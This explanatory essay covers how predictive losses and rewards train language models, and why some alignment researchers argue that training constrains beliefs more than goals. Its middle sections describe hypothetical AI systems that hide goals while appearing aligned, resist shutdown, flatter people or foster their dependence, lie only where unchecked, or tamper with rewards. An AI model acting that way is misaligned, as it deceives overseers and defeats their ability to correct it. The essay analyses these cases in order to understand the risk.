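# Dense Prediction Errors and Sparse Rewards: How Tightly Training Fixes a Model's Beliefs and Its Goals

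## Two kinds of training signal

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its numerical parameters in response to feedback. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get two kinds of feedback. A *predictive signal* measures the difference between the network's prediction of what comes next in some data and what did come next. An *evaluative signal* is a judgement of how good an output was, given as a reward, a score, or a record of which of two outputs somebody preferred. The network gets a predictive signal for roughly every word of text, but usually gets an evaluative signal only once per finished answer.

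Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, infer from this difference that training fixes a system's *world model* far more tightly than its *objective*. The world model is whatever in the system represents how its environment works and predicts what follows, and the objective is what the system in fact aims at. To judge this inference, one has to know how each signal changes a network and what people mean by "dense" and "sparse", two words that cover several things at once.

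### From raw text to graded answers

The Allen Institute for AI published the full recipe for its Tülu 3 models, so their training is easy to follow. The institute started with Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had already put through *pretraining*, the long first phase in which a network learns to predict text.

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. At each position in the training text, the program computes the next-token loss:

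$$L = -\log p(\text{correct token})$$

"Correct" here means only that this token appeared in the text. If the model gave it a probability of 0.99, the loss (in natural logarithms) is about 0.01. If the model gave it 0.001, the loss is 6.9. The program then computes the gradient, which shows how to shift each parameter to reduce the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly in that direction. The model computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is $p - 1$ for the correct token and $p$ for any other, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. Training on a single position therefore pushes the correct token's score up and every other token's score down, with a stronger downward push on tokens the model thought more likely. Leading models are trained on tens of trillions of positions, according to Thinking Machines'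 *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later phases of training, Lambert (2025) prompts the largest Llama 3.1 base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

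Three further phases account for the change. In the first, developers show the model about a million example exchanges. The loss is still the next-token loss, so the signal is still predictive in form, although somebody has selected the examples because they are good answers. The next phase uses about a million pairs of outputs, each with a *preference label* that records which output a judge preferred. The Tülu 3 team trains the language model directly on these pairs, but the classic method, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, first trains a second network to imitate the judge.

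This second network is a *reward model*. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number $r$. The Bradley-Terry formula, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a predicted choice:

$$P(\text{judge prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimises $-\log P$ of the judge's choice, so the loss has the same form as the next-token loss, with the human verdict in place of the next token. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would fit the labels equally well. The labels therefore can't determine where zero is. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), sets it by convention, shifting the scores so that the labelers'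 own written answers average zero.

Once the reward model exists, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Tülu 3's last phase uses a *verifier* instead of a learned reward model. The verifier is a program that compares the model's result with the known one, and the phase uses about 10,000 prompts that can be checked this way, mostly mathematics problems. An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the end of the answer, and an *outcome reward* is a single score for the whole episode that depends on its result. More recent recipes are longer. Lambert describes pipelines in which developers train several specialist models with reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model.

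### The policy gradient

In reinforcement learning the model is a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and for a language model each action is a token. The standard update is the policy gradient:

$$g = \sum_{t} A \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the token the model sampled at step $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the sampled token more likely. The *advantage* $A$ is a single number that measures how much better the attempt did than some average. A positive advantage makes all the sampled tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

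Lambert gives the full derivation. The goal is to raise the average reward over all possible attempts $\tau$, which is $\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. Since $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, the gradient of this average equals the average of $R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)$, which a program can estimate from a modest number of sampled attempts. The log-probability of an attempt is a sum of one term for each of the model's choices and one for each response of the environment. The environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero, and the update has no term comparing the environment's responses with what the model expected. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average gradient, which is why the formula has $A$ in place of $R$.

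The baseline can be very simple. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for tasks with checkable answers, the model attempts each prompt several times. The advantage of attempt $i$, as *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) defines it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The two successes get an advantage of about +1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. Within an attempt there are no distinctions at all: in the token-level gradient that *ReCo* (2026) writes out, the opening word, the decisive step and a stray comma all carry the same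 $A$.

The pretraining update is the policy gradient with the advantage $A$ set to 1 and the tokens taken from a book instead of from the model. In pretraining, the data supply the token the model should have predicted, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates the tokens and the advantage determines only whether they become more or less likely. When an attempt fails, the update doesn't indicate which tokens would have been better. The two procedures can also be combined, as when OpenAI added pretraining gradients to the reinforcement-learning updates for the main version of InstructGPT.

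### Four meanings of "dense"

A 1,000-token answer to "How long does a stone take to fall 80 metres?" might contain the physics, the arithmetic, a check of the arithmetic, and the conclusion "about four seconds". The same text could be a page in the pretraining data, or an attempt that the model writes and a verifier marks correct.

Rewards are usually called sparse because of how rarely they arrive. A dense signal arrives at every token or time step, while a sparse one arrives once or a few times per episode. The page yields 1,000 losses, while the attempt yields one reward. Preference labels are rarer still, since each one requires two such answers. The gap widens with length, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay on why reinforcement learning does so well on so little feedback, mentions attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens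 before a single score arrives. But frequency alone can mislead. Lambert describes outcome reward models, networks that estimate whether an answer is correct and are trained by copying the final verdict onto every token. The 1,000 labels on the stone answer then all repeat the same judgement.

How much information a signal carries is therefore a separate question from how often it arrives. The loss at one position picks out one token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, whereas the verifier only separates right from wrong. But many of the 1,000 tokens are easy to predict. After "metres per", the model already assigns a high probability to "second", so the loss there is close to zero. Thinking Machines estimates that when answers run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning provides roughly a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning. This estimate rests on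 the rough assumption that information grows in proportion to the token count.

Coverage, the range of situations that the training signals come from, also matters. All 1,000 losses and the one reward concern a single falling stone, and a million more answers about falling stones would add signals but no new kind of situation. Experiments with the video game CoinRun isolate this factor by changing the range of training situations while keeping the task the same. A software agent starts at the left of each level and has to dodge enemies and reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was at the far end of every training level. The trained agent ran skilfully to the end, and still did so in test levels where the coin was somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, then scattered the training coins over the last fifth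 of the level. An agent trained this way coped with coins anywhere.

The last difference is that the loss depends on what the page contains, while the reward depends on how the attempt is valued. The loss at the word "four" depends on whether the page has "four" at that point. If the page had a mistake there, training would push the model towards it just as firmly. The reward depends on whether the attempt counts as a success. A verifier does check a fact, but training uses the result as a verdict on the answer. A different grader, such as one who wanted a single line, could have given the same 1,000 tokens a zero even though the facts about falling stones were the same.

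*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* makes a related distinction between how much information a signal contains and how much of that information is relevant to the task. According to the essay, pretraining provides a lot of information, most of it irrelevant to any particular task, while a reward provides very little, all of it relevant. Its evidence is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers, with a loss at every token, improves the model less than reinforcement learning does. The author calls the essay speculative and assumes in a footnote that the reward captures exactly what the developers want. Without that assumption, a reward signal could contain only information about worth and still reinforce the wrong behaviour.

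### Reward and objective

The reward is a number that the developers' program computes during training, and the objective is what the trained system aims at. The policy gradient does not force the two to coincide, because it only multiplies changes to the parameters by the reward. In the usual set-up for language models, the reward does not appear in the text that the model reads.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) imagines a person who presses a reward button whenever an AI agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Turner expects the resulting agent to care about putting rubbish away and to have no particular interest in the button. He restricts the claim to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with an explicit model of the environment, and he says he had not analysed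 what changes when the network starts out as a pretrained language model, which is now the common case. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Both positions rely on the distinction between reward and a system's objective, because whether a system pursues reward for its own sake is a fact about its objective that has to be discovered.

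Turner also supplies a compact case of feedback that cannot settle an objective. Suppose that the exit is the only red object in every training maze:

- A system that aims to reach the exit earns full reward in every maze.
- A system that aims to reach red objects earns full reward in every maze.

*Underdetermination* means that several different objectives, or several different world models, fit all the training feedback equally well. For example, measurements of stones dropped from low towers fit a world model with constant gravity about as well as one in which gravity weakens with height.

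In the original CoinRun training, "get the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earned the same reward. A level with the coin in the middle would have been a *discriminating situation*, a training case in which two candidate objectives lead to different feedback. The training set contained none, so ten times as many levels of the same kind would still not have distinguished the two objectives. Something other than the reward determined which one the agent learned, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that running to the end was easier to learn.

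## The argument that training fixes beliefs more tightly than goals

The CoinRun agent could find its way through levels it had never seen, yet its training had not settled whether it was after the coin or the end of the level. Several alignment researchers expect the same split in far more capable systems. Their argument has six steps:

1. A system with a false belief about its environment makes wrong predictions.
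2. Training scores the system's predictions constantly.
3. The corrections all push towards one answer, because there is only one world to predict.
4. Training scores a system's goals only indirectly, through occasional judgements of its behaviour.
5. Many different goals lead to behaviour that passes the same judgements.
6. Learned goals therefore stay underdetermined where learned beliefs do not.

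The steps come from several writers, and none of them leans equally on all six.

### One world and many goals

The best-known version of this argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from very capable AI. According to point 21, questions about what the environment is like and how one's actions affect it have close to a single answer, and training pushes systems towards it. When a system believes something false, reality "hits back", as Yudkowsky puts it. The system's predictions fail, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A faulty way of forming beliefs also causes failed predictions, and he expects the repair to fit easily with the rest of the predictive machinery.

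Yudkowsky sees no counterpart for goals. A goal can match the loss on every training case and still differ from the intended goal on a wider range of cases, and no failed prediction reveals the difference. He also holds that careful thought wouldn't lead every system to the same goal, because many different goals are stable under reflection, meaning that a system that has one of them and thinks hard about it will decide to keep it.

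Suppose developers train an AI to produce as much diamond as possible, but it comes to care about calculating digits of pi instead. It also believes that producing diamond is the best way to get the chance to calculate them, perhaps because it has worked out what its developers want. It will then produce diamond as diligently as they want it to. Its beliefs may all be true, in which case its predictions will be accurate and there will be nothing for training to correct.

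Even though there is only one world, many world models fit any finite set of observations, as with the stones dropped from low towers, so training must also tend to pick the right one. In point 22 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that it does because general intelligence rests on a fairly simple structure that suits any environment with a lot of order in it. Training can find that structure, which keeps working in unfamiliar situations. He thinks alignment has no such simple core. If he is right, a tendency towards simple solutions still acts on goals, but it favours the simplest goal that fits the feedback, which may not be the one the developers intended. CoinRun may be an example of this. Yudkowsky calls point 21 a "very abstract story", and he gives no proof or experiment for either point.

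Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made a similar case in the same year. He compares good reasoning to an attractor well, a term from physics for a state that a system settles into from many different starting points. He thinks training leads to good reasoning in this way because very different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. But a system that reasons well could be optimising for almost anything. Soares calls the system's goal a free parameter, and he knows of nothing that pushes it as strongly towards what the developers want.

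He imagines a team that trains its AI on many games and simulations. The AI learns to follow objectives given in English, lets its operators remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well. Then it becomes general enough to master fields such as physics and bioengineering. Its skills carry over to the new situations, but it stops being willing to be shut down, because staying in operation helps with nearly any objective. Both men's main precedent is human evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people who can fly to the Moon but who also use contraception.

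Soares states this position more than he argues for it. He admits that he expects little new evidence before the dangerous stage, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He also expects models to give good answers to moral questions, so such answers don't count against his view. His forecast is therefore hard to test in advance, and its plausibility depends heavily on whether one accepts the picture of a well with a free parameter.

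### Why flawed training still teaches skill

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, gives a more detailed account of the pull towards competence in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, posted on 19 August 2026. He observes that developers never fully understand their training environments. Labels contain errors, programs contain bugs, and models find strategies that nobody considered. Training produces capable systems anyway because, he argues, general skill lowers almost any loss.

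If a team wants a model to memorise weather records but loads Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model won't recite weather records very well, but it will know more than it did before and may reason better. A video game that is much harder to control than its designers expected can still teach a model to keep track of a long sequence of events. Even a model that learns to trick a good verifier has to become cleverer to do so.

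Mistakes in training a model's values do not have this benefit. If raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, the model learns to be agreeable. Bushnaq adds a less obvious case, in which a model has acquired something like human empathy and then has to work through ten million calculus problems. It might spend some effort wondering whether this is a good use of its time, or whether its overseers think well of it. A model with a stranger objective and no such distractions would score slightly better, so training would favour it. A system that cared about what its developers care about would also avoid some dishonest ways of pleasing the graders, and would score lower as a result.

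These are thought experiments, and nobody knows how much good values would increase a model's loss. They also support a narrower claim than that training fixes beliefs. They suggest that a model trained on the wrong data still gains general competence and knowledge of whatever the data covered. The model trained on Spanish Wikipedia has become more capable, but most of its beliefs about the weather are as poor as before.

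The empathy example does not fit the six steps very well either. In the steps, many goals pass the same judgements, so training can't determine which one the model learns. In the example, the wrong goal earns a better score, so training favours it, and more feedback of the same kind would only reinforce it. A developer who sees a model with bad values therefore needs to know which problem occurred. The developer needs new test cases if the feedback didn't distinguish between two goals, but a better grader if it favoured the wrong one.

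### Errors that a system can find for itself

Bushnaq also argues that capable systems correct their own mistakes of fact and skill but have no similar tendency to correct their values. His main example is a model trained on data in which nearly every logarithm problem happened to have an answer beginning with the digit 2. The model learned a proper method for calculating logarithms because it needed to get the other digits right, but it also learned a strong tendency to put a 2 at the front.

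Later the model needs a logarithm for a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The simulation goes wrong, or the number contradicts some other result. The model traces the fault to the logarithm and recalculates it, ignoring its initial guess about the first digit. It might even catch the error before writing anything down. No trainer has to intervene, because the wrong logarithm interferes with the model's goal of making the simulation work.

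Suppose a model's developers want it to value being nice, but their ratings slightly favour flattery. The model comes to value things that seem nice, and also to value making people psychologically dependent on it. If it notices this second desire, it could get rid of it, but it could also get rid of the niceness or blend the two into a new trait, depending on what it already wants. A wrong value for a logarithm would get in the way of almost any plan that used it, but wanting people to be dependent doesn't get in the way of making them dependent.

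An exception would be a model that wanted to have whatever values its developers intended. It would treat the desire for dependence as an error and look for a way to remove it. Bushnaq replies that developers would first have to instil this wish cleanly enough for it to dominate the model's decisions. That might be easier than instilling a whole set of values correctly, since it is only one wish. But Yudkowsky argues that openness to correction conflicts with goal-directed reasoning, because a system can't achieve its original goal if somebody switches it off or alters it. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without actively seeking to be shut down.

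The contrast is persuasive for errors that spoil a task, but less so for false beliefs that never cause problems, which a system could hold indefinitely. A deployed model with fixed parameters can also work around the logarithm habit in one task and repeat it in the next, unless something carries the correction over. Self-correction in use therefore explains reliable performance better than it explains accurate stored beliefs. It also has nothing to do with how often training signals arrive, since it can continue after training ends.

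### Quantity and ground truth

The six steps conflate two theses. The *quantity thesis* is that evaluative signals are too few to determine a goal. The *ground-truth thesis* is that no fact of nature corrects a goal, however often someone judges the resulting behaviour. The words "constantly" and "occasional" express the first thesis, and the contrast between one world and many acceptable goals expresses the second.

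Yudkowsky's point 21 contains only the ground-truth thesis. Neither it nor Soares's picture of the well includes a claim about how often rewards arrive. Bushnaq comes closer to the quantity thesis when he observes that almost any contact with the world pushes a learner towards competence, while only deliberate supervision pushes it towards human values. But he blames the mistakes and gaps in that supervision more than the number of labels.

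One objection to the quantity thesis, taken alone, is that a goal may need very little feedback. Learning about the world takes an enormous amount of data, but once a model has learned what a summary is, its developers only have to direct it to produce one. Pretraining GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to summarise cost thousands. If aligning a system mostly means directing it towards concepts it already has, a small number of judgements could be enough. However, the number of judgements doesn't show whether they pick out the intended concept or a similar one.

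If the designers of CoinRun rewarded the agent at every step for getting closer to the coin, the signal would be dense, but the agent's goal would be as underdetermined as before. With the coin always at the far end, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end would take much the same route and collect much the same rewards. The ground-truth thesis would still apply in this case, although the quantity thesis would not.

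In the CoinRun experiment with scattered coins, the agent did learn the intended behaviour. There was still no automatic correction for goals, but the experimenters supplied one by adding levels in which the two goals required different behaviour. This was easy because they knew which two goals to separate, could build levels that separated them, and had a program that could always detect whether the agent had reached the coin.

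Yudkowsky doubts that developers of very capable systems will have these advantages. The most important test would be a situation in which an AI could really overpower its operators, and nobody can run that test repeatedly and grade the results. Developers can build a toy version, but he expects training on it to produce only shallow patches that fail once the system is reasoning about a real chance to overpower them. He also expects some problems to first appear at high levels of capability. One is a system deliberately appearing aligned during training, which would also make tests for other problems unreliable.

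The ground-truth thesis is therefore the stronger of the two, though it needs qualifying. There is no natural feedback on whether a goal is right or wrong, but people can provide it, and their feedback can determine much about a model's goals when they know what to test and can recognise the right result. How far the thesis supports pessimism depends on how often those conditions hold.

### Whether preference labels hit back too

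Critics of the argument point out that preference labels correct a model by the same kind of procedure as predictive losses do. Developers also work hard to collect examples of safe and harmful behaviour, and more capable models can help them collect better ones. On this view, preference labels shape a model as powerfully as predictive losses do, and enough varied data could eventually constrain even a system that outperforms people.

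The usual reply is that training on a preference loss moves the model towards a lower loss, which may not be what anybody wanted. Yudkowsky argues that more labels might not fix this, because raters make regular, predictable mistakes. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out as labels accumulated, but the most accurate model of the raters' answers includes their predictable ones. A system that learned the ratings perfectly would predict exactly when a misleading answer scores higher than an honest one. He adds that operators can't tell from a reward signal whether a system did what they wanted, deceived them, or took over the process that generates the reward.

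Predictive losses have a similar flaw, since they also teach a language model the mistakes in its training text. But a plan based on a false belief about the world can later fail and reveal the error, while flattery that keeps pleasing people leads to no such failure.

A reward can still be useful without capturing exactly what people want. Suppose a program learns to play tic-tac-toe as X, with a reward of +1 when X wins, −1 when O wins, and 0 at every other moment. A program that tampered with the scoring so that it always registered a win would also collect +1, but nobody expects ordinary training to produce that program rather than a decent player. Turner's argument that reward shapes a system without having to become its target applies here. The developers needed only a reward whose updates built up good play, not one that was safe to maximise by every conceivable means.

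The same could be true of honesty. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, the updates weaken whatever produced those lies. The model may become honest in general, or it may learn to lie only where nobody can check. The penalties are consistent with both outcomes, so anyone defending rewards this way still has to explain why training would favour the honest one.

Developers can revise a faulty reward only if they notice the problem, and people often fail to recognise a problem even in hindsight. It also isn't always clear what they should check the reward against, since what people say they want can differ from what they choose and from what they later wish they had chosen. Some researchers are less worried by this, arguing that people are inconsistent mostly about borderline cases, and that almost anyone would object to a plan that involved killing them, provided they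 understood it.

### How closely people supervise

The condition that people understand the plan is easier to meet when they follow an AI's work closely. Much of the dispute over beliefs and goals comes from different assumptions about how closely people will follow that work.

Optimists tend to picture an AI that works with people, or at least consults them often. People can judge many outcomes that they don't know how to bring about. Someone who couldn't design a new plague can still firmly oppose one, which is one reason some researchers hold that alignment generalises further than capabilities. When the AI's work opens up a new option, a person can decide whether to take it, and that decision provides feedback on the kind of case that earlier training missed. Human judgement then supplies much of the correction for goals that failed predictions supply for beliefs.

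Pessimists picture an AI that works alone for long stretches, proposing ideas, keeping the ones that hold up, and building on them. A group of mathematicians locked in a building with only pens and paper can learn new mathematics this way, because they can tell whether an argument is valid. An AI that could do the same in every field would keep creating situations that its training never covered. Contradictions and failed experiments could still expose its false beliefs, but when it faced new temptations or found new ways to read old instructions, nobody would be there to tell it which reading was intended.

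Both pictures can be accurate for different systems, or for the same system at different stages. A person who approves each step of a software project gives an AI far more correction than an owner who has it run a company and checks the accounts once a year. An AI that has to wait for approval of every new idea is less useful, so there is pressure to supervise less as systems improve.

Even constant supervision can only correct an AI towards what its supervisors already favour. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses despite the risk of a leak, and an AI that followed its funders' preferences would help with it. An AI that talked them out of it would need sound judgement that could not have come from its supervisors' approval.

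## What prediction errors correct, and what they miss

The argument compares how tightly training fixes a model's beliefs and its goals, so it depends on beliefs being firmly fixed. Prediction errors correct a great deal at once, but they can leave a mistake about the world in place if it has little effect on how well the model predicts the training data.

### A correction for every token in the vocabulary

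The slope of the next-token loss is $p - 1$ for the correct token's score and $p$ for any other. One formula covers both cases:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p_v - y_v$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and $y$ is the *one-hot target*, a list with a 1 for the correct token and a 0 for every other token. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives the formula from the softmax rule, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, which turns scores into probabilities. Under this rule, the loss for a correct token $c$ is $-z_c + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$.

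Suppose a toy model can predict only four tokens, and the text reads "The stone takes about four seconds". After "about", the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "four", 0.3 to "five", 0.15 to "nine" and 0.05 to "blue". The gradient with respect to the tokens' scores is then (−0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05). Training moves the scores in the opposite direction, so it raises the score for "four" and lowers the score for "five" six times as much as the score for "blue".

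The correction then travels back into the network. The model computes its scores from a *hidden state*, an internal list of numbers, using one row of weights $W_v$ for each token. *From Projection to Prediction* (2025) gives the gradient on the hidden state as $\sum_v (p_v - y_v) W_v$. An update shifts the hidden state towards the row for "four" and away from the average of all the rows, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The update also corrects earlier layers, including any that estimate how long stones take to fall.

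Even with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the text supplies only the identity of one token at each position. The model's own probabilities determine how much the probability of each other token falls. As *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains, the wrong tokens lose probability because the total has to stay at 1, without anyone having graded them individually.

Reinforcement learning also changes every score. For a sampled token, the policy gradient gives the same list $p - y$ multiplied by the advantage, but $y$ marks the token the model sampled instead of one from the data.

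### Predicting the next state of an environment

In *model-based reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts the environment's next state from its current state and the agent's action. The agent uses these predictions to decide what to do. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns video games such as Minecraft this way.

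At each step, an encoder turns the image on the screen into a compact summary. A second component carries a memory of earlier summaries and actions, and a predictor uses this memory to guess the new summary without seeing the new image. Other components use the memory and the summary to reconstruct the image, predict the reward, and predict whether the episode will continue. The loss at each step is

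$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

- The prediction loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$, measures the errors in the reconstructed image, the reward and the continuation signal.
- The dynamics loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$, measures the gap between the guessed summary and the one the encoder produced from the image. It trains the guess.
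- The representation loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$, measures the same gap but trains the encoder, so that its summaries become easier to predict.

An agent that chooses its own summaries could predict them perfectly by giving every image the same empty summary, but those predictions would be useless. The reconstruction error discourages this, because the agent can't redraw an image from an empty summary. Dreamer also switches off the other two losses whenever the gap is below about 1.44 bits, so that training concentrates on the prediction loss.

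A Minecraft episode can last 36,000 steps, and the agent earns rewards only for obtaining each of twelve items, the last of which is a diamond. But every step provides a whole image to compare with the agent's reconstruction. Dreamer's *actor*, the network that chooses actions, learns entirely from short sequences that the world model generates. Dreamer was the first algorithm to find diamonds without human examples or a staged curriculum.

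In another test, on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction errors or the reward and value errors from shaping the agent's internal representations. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction errors. This supports the idea that an agent learns about its surroundings mostly from dense predictive signals, although the experiment measured scores and not the accuracy of the world model.

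Dreamer also predicts reward, so a false belief about which events earn reward produces a prediction error, just as a false belief about walls does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes variants that drop image reconstruction and predict only internal representations, so observations constrain those representations less directly.

### What a false belief costs

Training penalises a false belief only where the belief changes a prediction. Imagine that a language model is wrong about the year in which a small bridge opened. In a 1,000-token article about the bridge, the mistake matters at one token, where it lowers the probability of the correct year from 0.9 to 0.5. The extra loss there is

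$$\log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.85 \text{ bits}$$

which is 0.00085 bits per token when averaged over the article.

Although the mistake adds little to the average loss, the correction isn't weak at the token where the year appears. There, the push on the correct year's score is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for a model without the mistake. But such corrections may be very rare. If the year appears once in a million tokens, the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit per token to the average loss, and a model with limited capacity can lower its loss more by learning almost anything else. If the year never affects a prediction, the mistake doesn't increase the loss at all.

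*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example using a variant of Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh uses no information about the state of the board. If the board has 1,000 rows, the program still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is rarely full.

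They also prove that, in a system with a finite number of states and fixed rules, a model has completely recovered the rules if it allows exactly the legal next tokens after every possible sequence. Near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee this. Any two different states eventually allow different continuations, but the difference may take hundreds of moves to appear. Until then, both states permit the same next tokens, so a model can confuse them without making a prediction error.

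### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The same study applied this reasoning to a real map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers turned taxi journeys into sequences, each containing an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". They trained three transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The first learned from 2.9 million shortest routes, the second from 31 million routes that were shortest on maps with slightly altered distances, and the third from 91 million random walks.

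Nearly every turn these models predicted was legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. But when two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, they should allow the same continuations, and the models often treated them differently. On a test of this consistency, where a perfect map would score 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10, the altered-distance model 0.05 and the random-walk model 0.50.

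Detours affected the two models differently. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random, its share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, fewer than one journey in ten was valid. For the random-walk model, 97% of journeys were still valid when half the turns were replaced. Yet the map the researchers drew from that model's routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that even this model was very far from recovering Manhattan's streets.

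Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later overturned that conclusion for the random-walk model in *World Modeling in Transformers* by examining the model's internal activity instead of only its routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity, at least 90% of the time, that the taxi was there. Editing the encoded position made the model act as if the taxi were somewhere else, which shows that the model uses this information. Given an intersection and a legal move, they could predict the internal representation of the next intersection in 89% of cases.

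The researchers traced the bad routes to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current one weakens, a similar pattern can take over. This tended to happen when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. These situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the states in the test that produced the strange map. When the researchers artificially strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

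The earlier diagnosis still holds for the models trained on efficient routes. Beckmann and colleagues could locate 99.6% of intersections in a model trained on random walks, but only 12.7% in a shortest-route model and 17.1% in an altered-distance model. Where the journeys go matters more here than how many turns each contains. Efficient routes contain few wrong turns, so a false belief about what lies beyond one changes fewer predictions during training than it would on random walks.

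Giving a model more to predict also helped. The main difference between two smaller random-walk models was that one also had to predict its own next internal state. The researchers could recover the next intersection in 94.8% of cases for that model, compared with 81.9% for the other.

### Ellipses and forces

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer also gets from the orbits to the force. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of planet positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits.

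The researchers then trained the model a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had already represented the orbits in Newton's terms. Its predictions were poor. A program that searched for the formula that best described them found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, with expressions such as the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the predictions came from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

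One part of this test was harder than it looks, because a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, yet the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. The model therefore had to predict a quantity that the tracks barely reveal. This makes a poor match to Newton's law less surprising, though it doesn't excuse the strange formulas.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found another cause in the model's design. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were no more related than distant ones. The model never fully learned which bins were close together, so it could hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

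Liu's team replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions each model received. A model given the last 100 positions encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly, and the reverse was true of a model given only the last two. A transformer can therefore learn something like Newton's account, but the loss didn't favour it. The models with more history predicted future positions better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

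Both studies left out the pull of planets on one another, so every planet in the data moved on an ellipse. A force law and a well-fitted ellipse give the same predictions for such orbits. The data had no case that would tell them apart, such as two heavy planets passing close together, so twenty billion tokens of prediction errors left the world model underdetermined. Rewards left the CoinRun agent's goal underdetermined for the same reason, since the original levels never had the coin in the middle.

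An ellipse is also a true description of these orbits. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that models may represent different parts of the world, at different levels of abstraction, depending on what helps them predict and decide. Even if there is only one world to predict, many partial descriptions of it can be accurate, and these give different predictions when conditions change.

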